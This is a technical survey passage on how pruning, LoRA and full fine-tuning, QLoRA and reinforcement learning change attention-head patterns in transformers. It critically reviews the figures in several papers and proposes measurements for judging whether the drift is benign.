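The idea that many heads are redundant goes back to two 2019 papers, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that they found a substantial fraction of heads could be zeroed without hurting performance on the tasks tested. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that researchers later removed up to 70% of the heads in a far larger model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT, with minimal loss on various tasks.

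Michel and colleagues estimated a head's importance by imagining a multiplier $m_h$ on its output, equal to 1 in the intact model, and asking how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h} \right|$$

This needs only one backward pass per input. But like ablating heads one at a time, it can underrate heads that can compensate for each other's removal.

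The score also ignores the attention pattern. A focused head and a diffuse one can have similar outputs and receive the same score. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, therefore combine importance with entropy, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}_h = \alpha \hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat H_h)$$

Their method removes the heads with the lowest scores, so it tends to keep focused ones. The table gives average scores for BERT on eight language tasks, where the intact model scored 86.8:

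| How heads are chosen | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 85.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Smallest weights first | 72.4 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| Lowest entropy first | 86.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Lowest importance first | 86.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Lowest combined score first | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.4 |

Removing focused heads first was worse than removing heads at random at 30% and 50% pruning, which supports keeping focused heads. But adding entropy to the importance score helped only a little. The paper's headline improvements of 15.2% in quality and 2.04 times in stability both match results on a single task at 50% pruning. The researchers also tuned $\alpha$ separately for each task and pruning level, an advantage the importance score alone didn't have.

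Low entropy can also mean that a head sends nearly all its attention to the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention to the start token as a reason to remove a head, whereas an entropy criterion would tend to keep it. Measuring both sink mass and the entropy of attention excluding the sink would separate focused heads from mostly inactive ones.

Using entropy to choose which heads to prune will very likely shift the average entropy of the remaining heads, even if none of them changes. The later check should therefore compare each remaining head's attention pattern with its own pattern before pruning.

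### Specialised heads and compensation

A few heads can be essential even when most can be removed. Retrieval heads, for example, find information in a long text and help copy it to the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them in four model families, where they made up less than 5% of all heads. Removing them caused retrieval to fail, while removing other heads at random did not.

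Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, can matter as much. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed them from models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a synthetic task, the two smaller models then performed at chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

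The result of a check on specialised heads depends on how the analyst identifies them. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by two definitions of a retrieval head. Removing the top 32 under the newer definition almost destroyed retrieval, while removing the top 32 under the original did much less harm. Only eight heads were on both lists. Some heads also hinder retrieval. *SEAL* (2025) found that removing a single head from a 7-billion-parameter model could raise or lower retrieval accuracy by about 20%.

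General pruning methods may not protect these heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) removed heads from OPT-66B in order of their importance to each task and measured the model's remaining induction ability. This ability declined slowly at first when heads were ranked using HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but faster when they were ranked using OpenBookQA, a science quiz. A pruned model can therefore do well on the task that guided the pruning and still have lost heads that another task needs.

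Other parts of the network may also hide the loss of a specialised head. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation on the indirect-object task. They removed heads that promote the right name and split the fall in logit difference, $H$, into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the gain from heads that normally suppress the right name and now suppress it less, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

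The researchers compared six Pythia models after removing heads that had together contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original score. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a quarter of the loss and ended 0.38 logits below its original score. One reason is that suppression was weaker in the larger model to begin with, at 5% of the logit difference compared with 25% in the smaller one, so there was less to release.

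They then zeroed half of all heads, chosen at random. When the selection included many of the most important heads, compensation again shrank as model size grew, but more typical selections showed no steady trend. Every selection spared the suppressing heads, some of which real pruning might remove. The study covers only one kind of prompt and doesn't track how attention patterns changed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a pruning level safe for a small model will be safe for a larger one.

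### Pruning individual weights

Most of these studies remove whole heads or neurons. Weight-level pruning, also called unstructured pruning, zeroes single entries throughout a matrix. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* explains that Wanda, a common method of this kind, keeps the most important weights in every row, so each head still works with fewer connections. Dilution by uniform heads is therefore unlikely, and any drift more likely reflects changes in working heads.

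Wanda scores a weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. For query weights, this ignores the keys that the query will meet. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, add that factor. If $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to component $i$ of the query, its score is

$$S_{ij} = W_{ij}^2 \, \|X_j\|^2 \, \|K_i\|^2$$

where $X_j$ and $K_i$ collect the values of that input and that key component over all tokens. This is exactly the squared error that deleting the one weight would cause in the query-key products. Key weights get a matching score that uses the queries.

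The researchers pruned only the query and key weights of 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table compares the two methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with 80% of those weights removed:

| Model and method | Relative error in query-key products | Perplexity | Perplexity before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda | 7.4% | 4.55 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2, QK-Wanda | 1.0% | 3.63 | 3.32 |
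| Llama 3.1, Wanda | 5.3% | 4.98 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, QK-Wanda | 3.3% | 18.89 | 2.81 |

QK-Wanda reduced the squared error in the attention scores of both models but made the perplexity of Llama 3.1 far worse. Like other squared errors in the scores, this one counts harmless constant shifts and gives no extra weight to the tokens that receive the most attention. It also ignores position rotations and includes pairs of tokens that the causal mask would hide.

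Ilin and Richtárik tried a version that corrected for the mask, the rotations and constant shifts. Perplexity fell to 13.67, still well above Wanda's 4.98, so the lack of these corrections explains at most part of the problem. The error measure also uses the original model's inputs at every layer, so it misses damage that builds up from layer to layer. Measuring the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' attention patterns, with the pruned model run in full, would include both the softmax and the accumulated damage.

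Other work on weight-level or channel pruning gives little direct evidence about attention patterns. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines features in the residual stream of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. *SparseLoRA* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows attention maps for one head after dropping half the query and key channels. The map from its selection method looks closer to the original than the one from random selection, but this is a visual comparison over 25 tokens, not a measurement over all heads.

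### After retraining

Further training can recover some of the accuracy lost to pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* reports this for SliceGPT, which removes whole directions from a model's internal representations. The intact BERT model had an average score of 86.8. Tuning raised the average from 55.6 to 74.6 after 10% pruning, and from 54.1 to 68.6 after 50% pruning.

These scores don't measure whether the original attention patterns returned. Retraining could restore a name mover's attention to "Mary", or it could train another head or an MLP to supply the answer. Comparing the pruned model's attention with the original's, both before and after retraining, would show which heads recovered. A head that still differs after accuracy has returned is a good candidate for activation patching, since the head may no longer be necessary for that task.

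## Checking a fine-tuned model or adapter

Fine-tuning, unlike quantization or pruning, is meant to change how a model behaves, so some attention drift is normal. A check has to measure where the drift occurred and whether it extends to text unrelated to the training task. The low rank of a LoRA adapter limits how the attention scores can change, so part of the answer can be derived algebraically.

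### What an adapter does to the scores

An adapter of rank $r$ on the query matrix adds $cBA$ to it, where $c = \alpha/r$ and $\alpha$ is a constant that the practitioner chooses. For one head, let $A_h$ be the columns of $A$ that belong to it. The head's query at position $i$ changes by $c\,x_i B A_h$, so its score for token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(x_i B)\,(A_h k_j^\top)$$

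Each bracket is a list of $r$ numbers. The first list depends only on the query token, and the second depends only on the key token. The matrix $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ changes by $cBA_hW_K^\top$, which has rank at most $r$ because a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors.

With rank 1, the adapter can only strengthen or reverse one fixed preference among the keys. In the three-token example from the first section, suppose it adds $z \times (0, 0, 2, 0)$ to each query, with $z = 1$ at "sat" and $z = -0.5$ at "cat". At "sat", the scores for "the", "cat" and "sat" change by (0, 1, 1), and the attention pattern changes from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). At "cat", the scores for "the" and "cat" change by (0, −0.5), and the pattern changes from (0.622, 0.378) to (0.731, 0.269). Attention shifts away from "the" at "sat" and toward it at "cat", but both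 score changes are multiples of (0, 1, 1), without the third entry at "cat".

All heads in a layer share $B$, so they get the same $r$ numbers about the reading position and differ only in how they use them. The rank limit matters for a single head only if $r$ is smaller than the head dimension, because even full training can't change a head's query matrix by a rank higher than the head dimension.

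| What training changes | Direct change in the layer's scores | Highest rank of the change in $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, with LoRA | Yes | $r$ |
| Keys, with LoRA | Yes | $r$ |
| Queries and keys, with LoRA | Yes | $2r$ |
| Values, outputs or MLPs, with LoRA | No | 0 |
| All weights, with full fine-tuning | Yes | $2d_h$ |

In models that rotate queries and keys by position, these limits hold separately for each distance between two tokens. The softmax is applied after the scores are computed, so the change in the attention pattern may not have low rank.

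Adapters make it easy to separate direct from indirect drift because you can switch them off selectively. Running the model with only the query and key adapters active, then with only the others, and then with all of them shows which group causes a head's drift. The drifts from the first two runs won't add up exactly to the drift from the third, because changes in the residual stream also alter the input to the query and key adapters.

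### Eighty CLIP models at four learning rates

In a single-author preprint (April 2026), the independent researcher Xia compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 80 runs at matched learning rates. Xia trained the 12-layer image half of CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT satellite images and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of pet photographs labelled by breed. Each method used learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005, with five random seeds per rate. The LoRA runs used rank-8 adapters on queries and values, and also trained the classifier and the final image projection.

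The attention measure is the entropy of the summary token's attention over the 49 image patches, as a percentage change from the original model. To test what the models had kept, Xia had them classify CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, without any training on it. The original model got 60.2% right. The last three columns of the table are averages over all 20 runs:

| Dataset and method | Entropy change, lowest to highest rate | Average entropy change | Accuracy on target task | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
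|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full | +1.83% to −3.99% | −0.47% | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | Between +0.68% and +1.50% | +1.18% | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets, full | Between −1.57% and −3.63% | −2.32% | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets, LoRA | +0.01% to −0.75% | −0.33% | 70.76% | 58.01% |

On EuroSAT, the learning rate determined whether full fine-tuning spread attention out or concentrated it. The average change of −0.47% combines changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how large the change was in either direction. LoRA spread attention out slightly at every learning rate.

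Attention contracted most in the last layers. At the highest rate on Pets, entropy in layer 12 fell by 20.3% after full fine-tuning and by 11.5% after LoRA. If a head had started with even attention over all 49 patches, a 20.3% fall would reduce its effective support to about 22 patches. LoRA's average change over all layers was −0.75%, so the other eleven layers can only have changed slightly on average.

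Averaging over learning rates also understates LoRA's performance on the target task. Its average accuracy of 70.8% on Pets includes runs at the lowest rate, which reached only 19.1% because the adapters had barely learned the task. Attention in those runs was almost unchanged (+0.01%), and CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed near the original. At the highest rate, LoRA reached 91.9% on Pets, slightly better than the best full fine-tuning result of 91.2%.

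Xia's supporting experiments suggest that the direction of drift depends on the model. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 3.57% in ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, but lowered it by 0.14% in ViT-B/32. LoRA raised it by 0.58% in ViT-B/16 and lowered it by 0.59% in ViT-B/32. The two methods had similar attention rollout entropies, 5.593 and 5.605 bits. Both rollouts were almost uniform, since the maximum for 49 patches is 5.615 bits. The methods differed more in CKA similarity to the original model, which averaged 0.815 across layers for LoRA and 0.694 for full fine-tuning.

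### Is an equal learning rate a fair match?

An equal learning rate doesn't produce equally large weight changes. AdamW, the optimizer in Xia's runs, changes each trained number by about the learning rate $\eta$ in its first step. In full fine-tuning, each weight therefore changes by about $\eta$. In LoRA, one of the thin matrices normally starts at zero, and the other at random values of up to $1/\sqrt{768}$ in a model as wide as this one. If the signs are independent, the typical change in a weight with $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$ is

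$$2 \times \sqrt{8} \times \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{3 \times 768}} \approx 0.12\,\eta$$

This is about an eighth as large as in full fine-tuning. The ratio changes as training continues, but it fits the learning rates researchers find when they tune the two methods separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used a learning rate of 0.0003 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, because those rates gave about the same test loss. In Xia's 80 runs, the best learning rate on Pets was five times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

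Comparing the CLIP models at equal accuracy gives a different result for each dataset. On EuroSAT, LoRA reached 98.83% at its highest learning rate. In a separate sweep of learning rates, full fine-tuning reached 98.85% at the lowest rate and raised entropy by 1.45%, which is within LoRA's range. In this comparison, the apparent contrast between LoRA spreading attention and full fine-tuning concentrating it disappears. In the same sweep, full fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00005 reached 98.89% but lowered entropy by 4.19%, so target accuracy is a very poor measure of drift.

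LoRA's advantage remains on Pets. The best LoRA and full fine-tuning settings had nearly equal target accuracy, but the LoRA models scored 51.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.0% for the fully fine-tuned models. LoRA also changed average entropy less than full fine-tuning did at any learning rate.

Even then, low rank may not be the cause. Full fine-tuning changed every weight in the image encoder, while LoRA changed only the query and value matrices. Training those matrices at full rank, with everything else frozen, would show whether the benefit comes from the low rank or from leaving the other weights unchanged. For someone choosing between two finished models, this distinction matters less than the results at equal accuracy.

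### Rank and scaling

Practitioners often describe an adapter by its rank, but the size of its update also depends on $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used $r = 256$ and $\alpha = 16$, which multiplies $BA$ by 1/16. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which multiplies $BA$ by 2 at every rank. Changing the rank while holding $\alpha$ fixed also changes this multiplier, so the comparison mixes the effects of both.

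Rathore and colleagues trained adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested ranks from 8 to 128 against full fine-tuning:

| Model and test | Before | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 37.0% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 56.3% |
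| Qwen, MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 71.3% |

Rank hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but changed accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by up to eight points. The size of the weight update grew roughly with the logarithm of the rank. The lower scores after full fine-tuning are hard to interpret because the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so the objection from the previous section also applies here.

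The large gains on MMLU may partly reflect the answer format. An answer counted as correct only if its text exactly matched the expected string, and Llama scored 37.0% this way before training, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 63.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. An adapter that mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly could change attention in a few heads near the output and leave the rest unchanged, so large gains don't imply that large drift was necessary.

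The rank study tested the importance of attention heads by zeroing one at a time and recording how much the probability of the right answer fell. A small group of heads in the middle and late layers mattered most. Rathore and colleagues infer that LoRA and full fine-tuning rely on different heads. The study did not measure attention patterns directly, and a head can become more important without any change in its pattern, for example if fine-tuning changes its value vectors or makes a later layer use its output more.

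In Xia's single runs on EuroSAT, entropy rose by 0.98% at rank 4, 0.58% at rank 8 and 0.44% at rank 16. CIFAR-100 accuracy at those ranks was 40.5%, 47.3% and 39.4%, with no steady trend. Neither study shows that a low rank guarantees small drift.

### Different updates, similar attention

The weight updates from LoRA and full fine-tuning can look very different even when the models perform about equally well. To compare them, Chen and colleagues borrowed a measure from quantum physics, which they use only as mathematics. They reshape a matrix, split it in two at a chosen point and compute the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure the strength of each independent direction in it. The entropy of their squares, scaled to sum to one, is

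$$S = -\sum_k \lambda_k^2 \log \lambda_k^2, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}}$$

$S$ is zero if one direction accounts for the whole matrix and large if many directions contribute. For the updates to the query and value matrices, the plot of $S$ against the split point dipped in the middle. The dip deepened during LoRA training with $\alpha = 16$ and became shallower during full fine-tuning. For attention matrices and a matrix of similarities between the attention outputs, $S$ was low throughout and barely changed with training steps or with LoRA's $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention smooths out differences between the updates, which would explain why LoRA works as well as it does.

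This result doesn't show that the heads read from the same tokens. For the split between rows and columns, $S$ depends only on the singular values of the attention matrix, which stay the same if every position moves its attention from one token to another. A head that always reads from the second token and a head that always reads from the third both have an $S$ close to zero. $S$ is also low for a head with an attention sink, because sending nearly all attention to the first token makes one singular value much larger than the rest, however the head distributes its remaining attention. Like Shannon entropy, $S$ needs to be paired with a token-by-token measure such as Jensen-Shannon divergence.

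The attention comparisons also varied LoRA's training steps and scaling, which is a narrower test than directly comparing attention after LoRA with attention after full fine-tuning. The rank of 256 is unusually high and exceeds this Llama model's head dimension of 64, so it did not limit how any single head's scores could change.

### How a small update can grow with depth

A theoretical paper describes conditions under which a small update has a large effect. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study a simplified transformer without MLPs that applies the same single head in every layer. The ICML 2026 conference lists the paper under a different title, *The impact of LoRA on Oversmoothing*. In the version with normalization, each token is a point on a sphere that moves as depth $t$ increases:

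$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i} \sum_j a_{ij}\, V x_j$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix and $P_{x_i}$ removes any movement that would take the token off the sphere. The tokens gather in clusters as depth grows. The researchers use the movement of these clusters as a proxy for forgetting because a model's predictions depend on its final representations.

Their clearest result assumes that $V$ equals the query-key matrix, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If all tokens start on the same side as its leading eigenvector $u_1$, they converge to it. Let "gap" be the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. A symmetric update $\Delta V$ has a part $a$ that acts along $u_1$, a part $b$ that mixes $u_1$ with other directions and a part $E$ that acts among those other directions. The tokens still converge to one point near the old one if

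$$\text{gap} + a > 2\|b\| + \|E\|$$

Suppose $V$ has eigenvalues 3 and 2, and the update only mixes the two directions, with strength 0.1. The leading direction then turns by 5.7 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 2.1 and 2, the same update turns it by 31.7 degrees and the condition fails. The effect of an update therefore depends on both its size and whether it mixes directions whose eigenvalues are close in the original matrix.

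Koubbi and colleagues also identify two thresholds in the model. If a random update is small enough, tokens stay near their original clusters. A given update can also leave them there up to a critical depth, after which they diverge. The general bound on this divergence grows doubly exponentially with depth, so it is far too loose to predict drift in a particular model. In their exploratory experiments on real language models, when the representations moved, predictions on the original kind of text also got worse.

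The late-layer contraction in CLIP only weakly supports this account. Every adapter changes the residual stream, and later heads receive the accumulated changes from all earlier layers, so drift would tend to be larger there even if the account were wrong. A more specific test would be to measure how much of each update overlaps with directions that the original matrix barely separates, then check whether that overlap predicts drift better than the update's size does.

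### Summarization in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) compared attention in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 before and after training it to summarize news articles. After full fine-tuning, 62% of heads (about 89 of 144) had lower entropy. The largest drop was 0.47, in head 11 of layer 4. The two heads whose patterns changed most had KL divergences of 0.85 and 0.78 from the original.

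The 62% counts every head whose entropy fell, however slightly. There is no noise floor or second training run to compare against, so some of these heads may not have changed meaningfully. Mishra interprets the lower entropy as a shift towards important content, but entropy alone doesn't identify which tokens the heads attend to.

The paper also compares KL divergence by layer for the original, fully fine-tuned and LoRA models. In layer 2, the divergence was 0.024 between the original and fully fine-tuned models, and 0.014 between the fully fine-tuned and LoRA models. These figures don't establish that LoRA changed attention less, although Mishra takes them as a sign that it did. For small changes, the square root of KL divergence behaves roughly like a distance. The distances here are 0.155 and 0.118, so the original and LoRA models could be anywhere from 0.037 to 0.273 apart, which corresponds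 to a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.075. In this layer, the LoRA model could therefore have been closer to either the original or the fully fine-tuned model.

The layer figures also don't fit the head figures. A head with a divergence of 0.85 would raise the average of its 12-head layer to at least 0.07, but the highest layer value is 0.024. Mishra may have averaged the heads' patterns before computing the layer values, which can only lower the divergence. This might also explain why the paper names layers 5 to 8 as the most changed in one place and layers 2, 3 and 5 in another.

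Mishra then trained adapters only in layers 2, 3 and 5. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, this model scored 0.182, compared with 0.148 for ordinary LoRA, 0.186 for full fine-tuning and 0.137 for the original model. The targeted run also used a higher learning rate and a smaller batch, so the gain doesn't prove that these three layers form a summarization circuit. Adapters in three other layers, trained with the same settings, would be a suitable control.

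### Where a relevance ranker changed

Restoring the original weights in part of a fine-tuned model gives stronger evidence about which changes matter. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) did this in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* with RankLLaMA-7B, which scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. Its developers had trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices and MLPs in all 32 layers of Llama 2.

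The researchers ran two kinds of test. One kept the attention adapters in only one head, layer or block of layers, and the other removed them from only that part. The MLP adapters stayed active in both. For each of 50 queries, each model ranked 100 passages, one relevant and 99 random. On NDCG, a ranking score whose maximum is 1, the fine-tuned model got 0.911. The original model got 0.199, which is no better than the roughly 0.21 expected from random ordering.

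The adapters in layers 10 to 18 mattered most. Keeping the adapters in a block of six layers in this region raised NDCG by more than 0.4, over half of the total gain. Removing the adapters from layers 13 to 18 did more damage than removing them from any other block of six. Layers 14 and 29 stood out in tests of single layers. Some of the gain from keeping a block must come from the MLP adapters, because the comparison is with the original model, which has none. A model with only the MLP adapters would be a better baseline for measuring what the attention adapters add.

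To see how attention had changed, Perlman and colleagues divided token pairs into classes, such as passage tokens reading from the query. For a class $P_f$, they measured its share of all attention that did not go to the sink, which in this model was always the first token:

$$N_f = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in P_f} a_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} a_{ij}}$$

The researchers averaged their measure over 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs. After fine-tuning, passage tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 on, with large differences between heads. Attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 on, although a ranker might seem to need it. The researchers note that their measure can't detect matches between different words with similar meanings.

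$N_f$ can exaggerate a change in a head with a strong sink. If 99% of a head's attention goes to the sink, moving 0.2% of its total attention to the query can raise $N_f$ from 0.2 to 0.4. Reporting the sink mass alongside $N_f$ would prevent this misreading.

Adapters helped most in the layers where attention to rare words rose most. Over blocks of six layers, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the researchers kept the adapters and −0.89 when they removed them. For attention from passage tokens to the query, it was 0.71 and −0.68. These correlations are less precise than they look, because the 27 blocks overlap and at most five of them share no layers with one another. The pattern was similar for a second ranker, trained on whole documents. Keeping its adapters in about layers 7 to 16 recovered over 70% of the gain.

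Restoring a layer's original attention weight matrices undoes the changes to its values and outputs as well as to its queries and keys, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the attention patterns. Inserting only the original patterns into the fine-tuned model, as in the patching tests described earlier, would show whether the new patterns themselves improve the ranking.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

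Developers usually train a chat or reasoning model to imitate written examples first, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Perlman and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning made language models attend more to the instruction's tokens. They also cite *Thinking Sparks!*, by Park and colleagues (2025), which found that the later training of reasoning models creates circuits of attention heads that the base model lacks, and that ablation can isolate these circuits. These are second-hand summaries, and the summary of *Thinking Sparks!* doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

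To separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, one needs the base model and a copy of the model saved after each stage. Comparing each model with the one before it shows which stage caused a change. Comparing only the first and last could miss a head whose attention changed in one stage and changed back in the next.

The choice of text matters more for reinforcement learning than for other interventions, because the model is trained on its own answers, which may be unusual text for the supervised model it started from. Running both models on saved answers from each would show whether the change in attention depends on which model generated the text. Developers often penalize the model during this training if its next-token probabilities move too far from those of the starting model. The penalty limits changes in output but doesn't guarantee that attention stays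 the same, because different attention patterns can produce the same output.

### Drift that reverses during training

A single check at the end of training can also miss changes within one stage. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to turn a text into a vector for grouping similar texts. They placed each text in a prompt that ended with "belongs to the following cluster:" and used the last token's representation as the vector. The model scored 46.8% on a set of clustering tasks with the prompt alone, and the best LoRA model scored 53.9%.

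In the last layer, the final token attended mostly to itself at every stage. Before training, the rest of its attention for the sentence "a man is driving a car" went largely to the words of the prompt. After about 100 steps, that remaining attention had shifted to "man", "driving" and "car". With much longer training, attention spread more evenly over the sequence again and performance fell.

The paper gives two step counts for the overtrained model, 2,500 in the text and 20,000 in a figure caption. The lower count is more plausible because the paper elsewhere describes runs that levelled off between 500 and 2,500 steps and took under 30 minutes. It doesn't confirm either count, though, so the timing of events is less clear than their order.

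The evidence is a plot of one layer's attention, averaged over heads, for one sentence, which the researchers checked against other sentences. They didn't test whether the wider attention caused the decline. Still, the result is a good reason to save several checkpoints. If entropy first falls and then rises, the final model can have the same entropy as the reference even though it attends to different tokens.

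### Adapters on a quantized model

QLoRA saves memory by storing the frozen model in 4 bits and training a LoRA adapter on top of it. The final model differs from the 16-bit original because of both the rounding and the adapter.

Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, used QLoRA on five models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices to sort film reviews into five levels of sentiment. They then averaged the last layer's attention over all heads and measured how much of it connected noun phrases, which they call entities, with each other and with other tokens. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

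| Model | Accuracy before and after | Entity to entity | Entity to other | Other to other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38% to 60% | −0.91 | +0.95 | +0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% to 52% | −0.94 | +0.52 | +3.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% to 52% | −0.62 | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% to 52% | −0.49 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% to 61% | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 |

The paper's text says that attention between entities increased in all five models and that attention among other tokens fell. In its table, however, attention between entities fell and attention among other tokens rose in four of the five. Phi-3.5-mini gained 19 points in accuracy, but none of its three attention shares moved by more than 0.16 points, so changes in these shares can't explain its improvement.

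The three shares should add up to 100%, so their changes should add up to zero. For Llama-3.2-1B they add up to +2.80. The total may include the start token while none of the three classes does. The surplus would then be attention that left the sink, which would be a more notable change than the ones the paper discusses.

The paper also leaves open whether the models ran in 4 bits before training. If they ran in 16 bits, its figures combine the effects of rounding and the adapter. Separating the two requires three runs on the same text: the 16-bit original, the quantized model without the adapter, and the quantized model with it. For each token's score, the two changes add up exactly:

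$$e_{\text{total}} = e_{\text{rounding}} + e_{\text{adapter}}$$

KL divergences don't add up in this way. With the half-variance approximation for small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{rounding}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{adapter}}) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_{\text{rounding}}, e_{\text{adapter}})$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 for rounding and 0.4 for the adapter. If the two changes are uncorrelated, the total is about 0.125 nats. If their correlation is −0.5, the total is about 0.065 nats, which is less than the 0.08 nats from the adapter alone. A negative correlation means that the adapter partly undoes the rounding errors as well as learning the task.

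An adapter usually can't undo much of the rounding error, because the error is spread over almost all directions. If the errors in a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix behave like independent random numbers, the 16 strongest directions contain about 3% of their total squared size. The adapter can do better when a few large activations dominate the input, because it needs to correct only the weights multiplied by those activations. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that low-rank corrections did not rescue their 2-bit models.

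The way someone deploys the adapter also changes the result. Running it separately beside the 4-bit weights keeps the setup used in training. Adding it to the original 16-bit weights removes the rounding errors that were present during training. Quantizing that sum creates new rounding errors that the adapter was not trained to correct. These are three different models, so the attention check should use the one that will be deployed.

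## Deciding whether a change is benign

A change in attention is benign if the model keeps the behaviours its users need. Evaluators have to name those behaviours first, because the same intervention can preserve some abilities and damage others. CLIP models that Xia fine-tuned on satellite images kept 84% of their original accuracy at recognising food, but only 41% at recognising everyday objects.

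For a language model, the list would normally include the target task, general ability and recall of facts from long texts. A chat model may also need to keep refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Each behaviour needs its own test and a margin, the largest loss users would accept. The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results. A change is benign if the tests show that every loss is smaller than its margin. The verdict doesn't cover behaviours missing from the list.

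### Can attention drift predict forgetting?

Xia's November 2026 forgetting study tested whether internal changes can signal that a model has lost abilities outside its training task. The 48 core runs used the same CLIP model, tasks (EuroSAT and pets) and training methods as the 80 runs in the previous section, with three seeds at each of four learning rates. Another 36 runs repeated the comparison on ViT-B/16. After settling the analysis, Xia added 48 runs on two new tasks, textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB), to test the conclusions.

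The outcome was retention, the percentage of its original accuracy that a model kept on a task it had not been trained on. The main such task was CIFAR-100. Xia compared several possible warning signals, all measured on unlabeled images from the training task. One was the change in attention entropy. Another was linear CKA, which compares the two models' features. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the features of the summary token in one layer, with a row for each image and the column averages subtracted, then

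$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Xia averaged this over the 12 layers. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with retention on CIFAR-100:

| Signal | 48 core runs | 48 runs on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy, with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Size of the entropy change | −0.84 | −0.73 |
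| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
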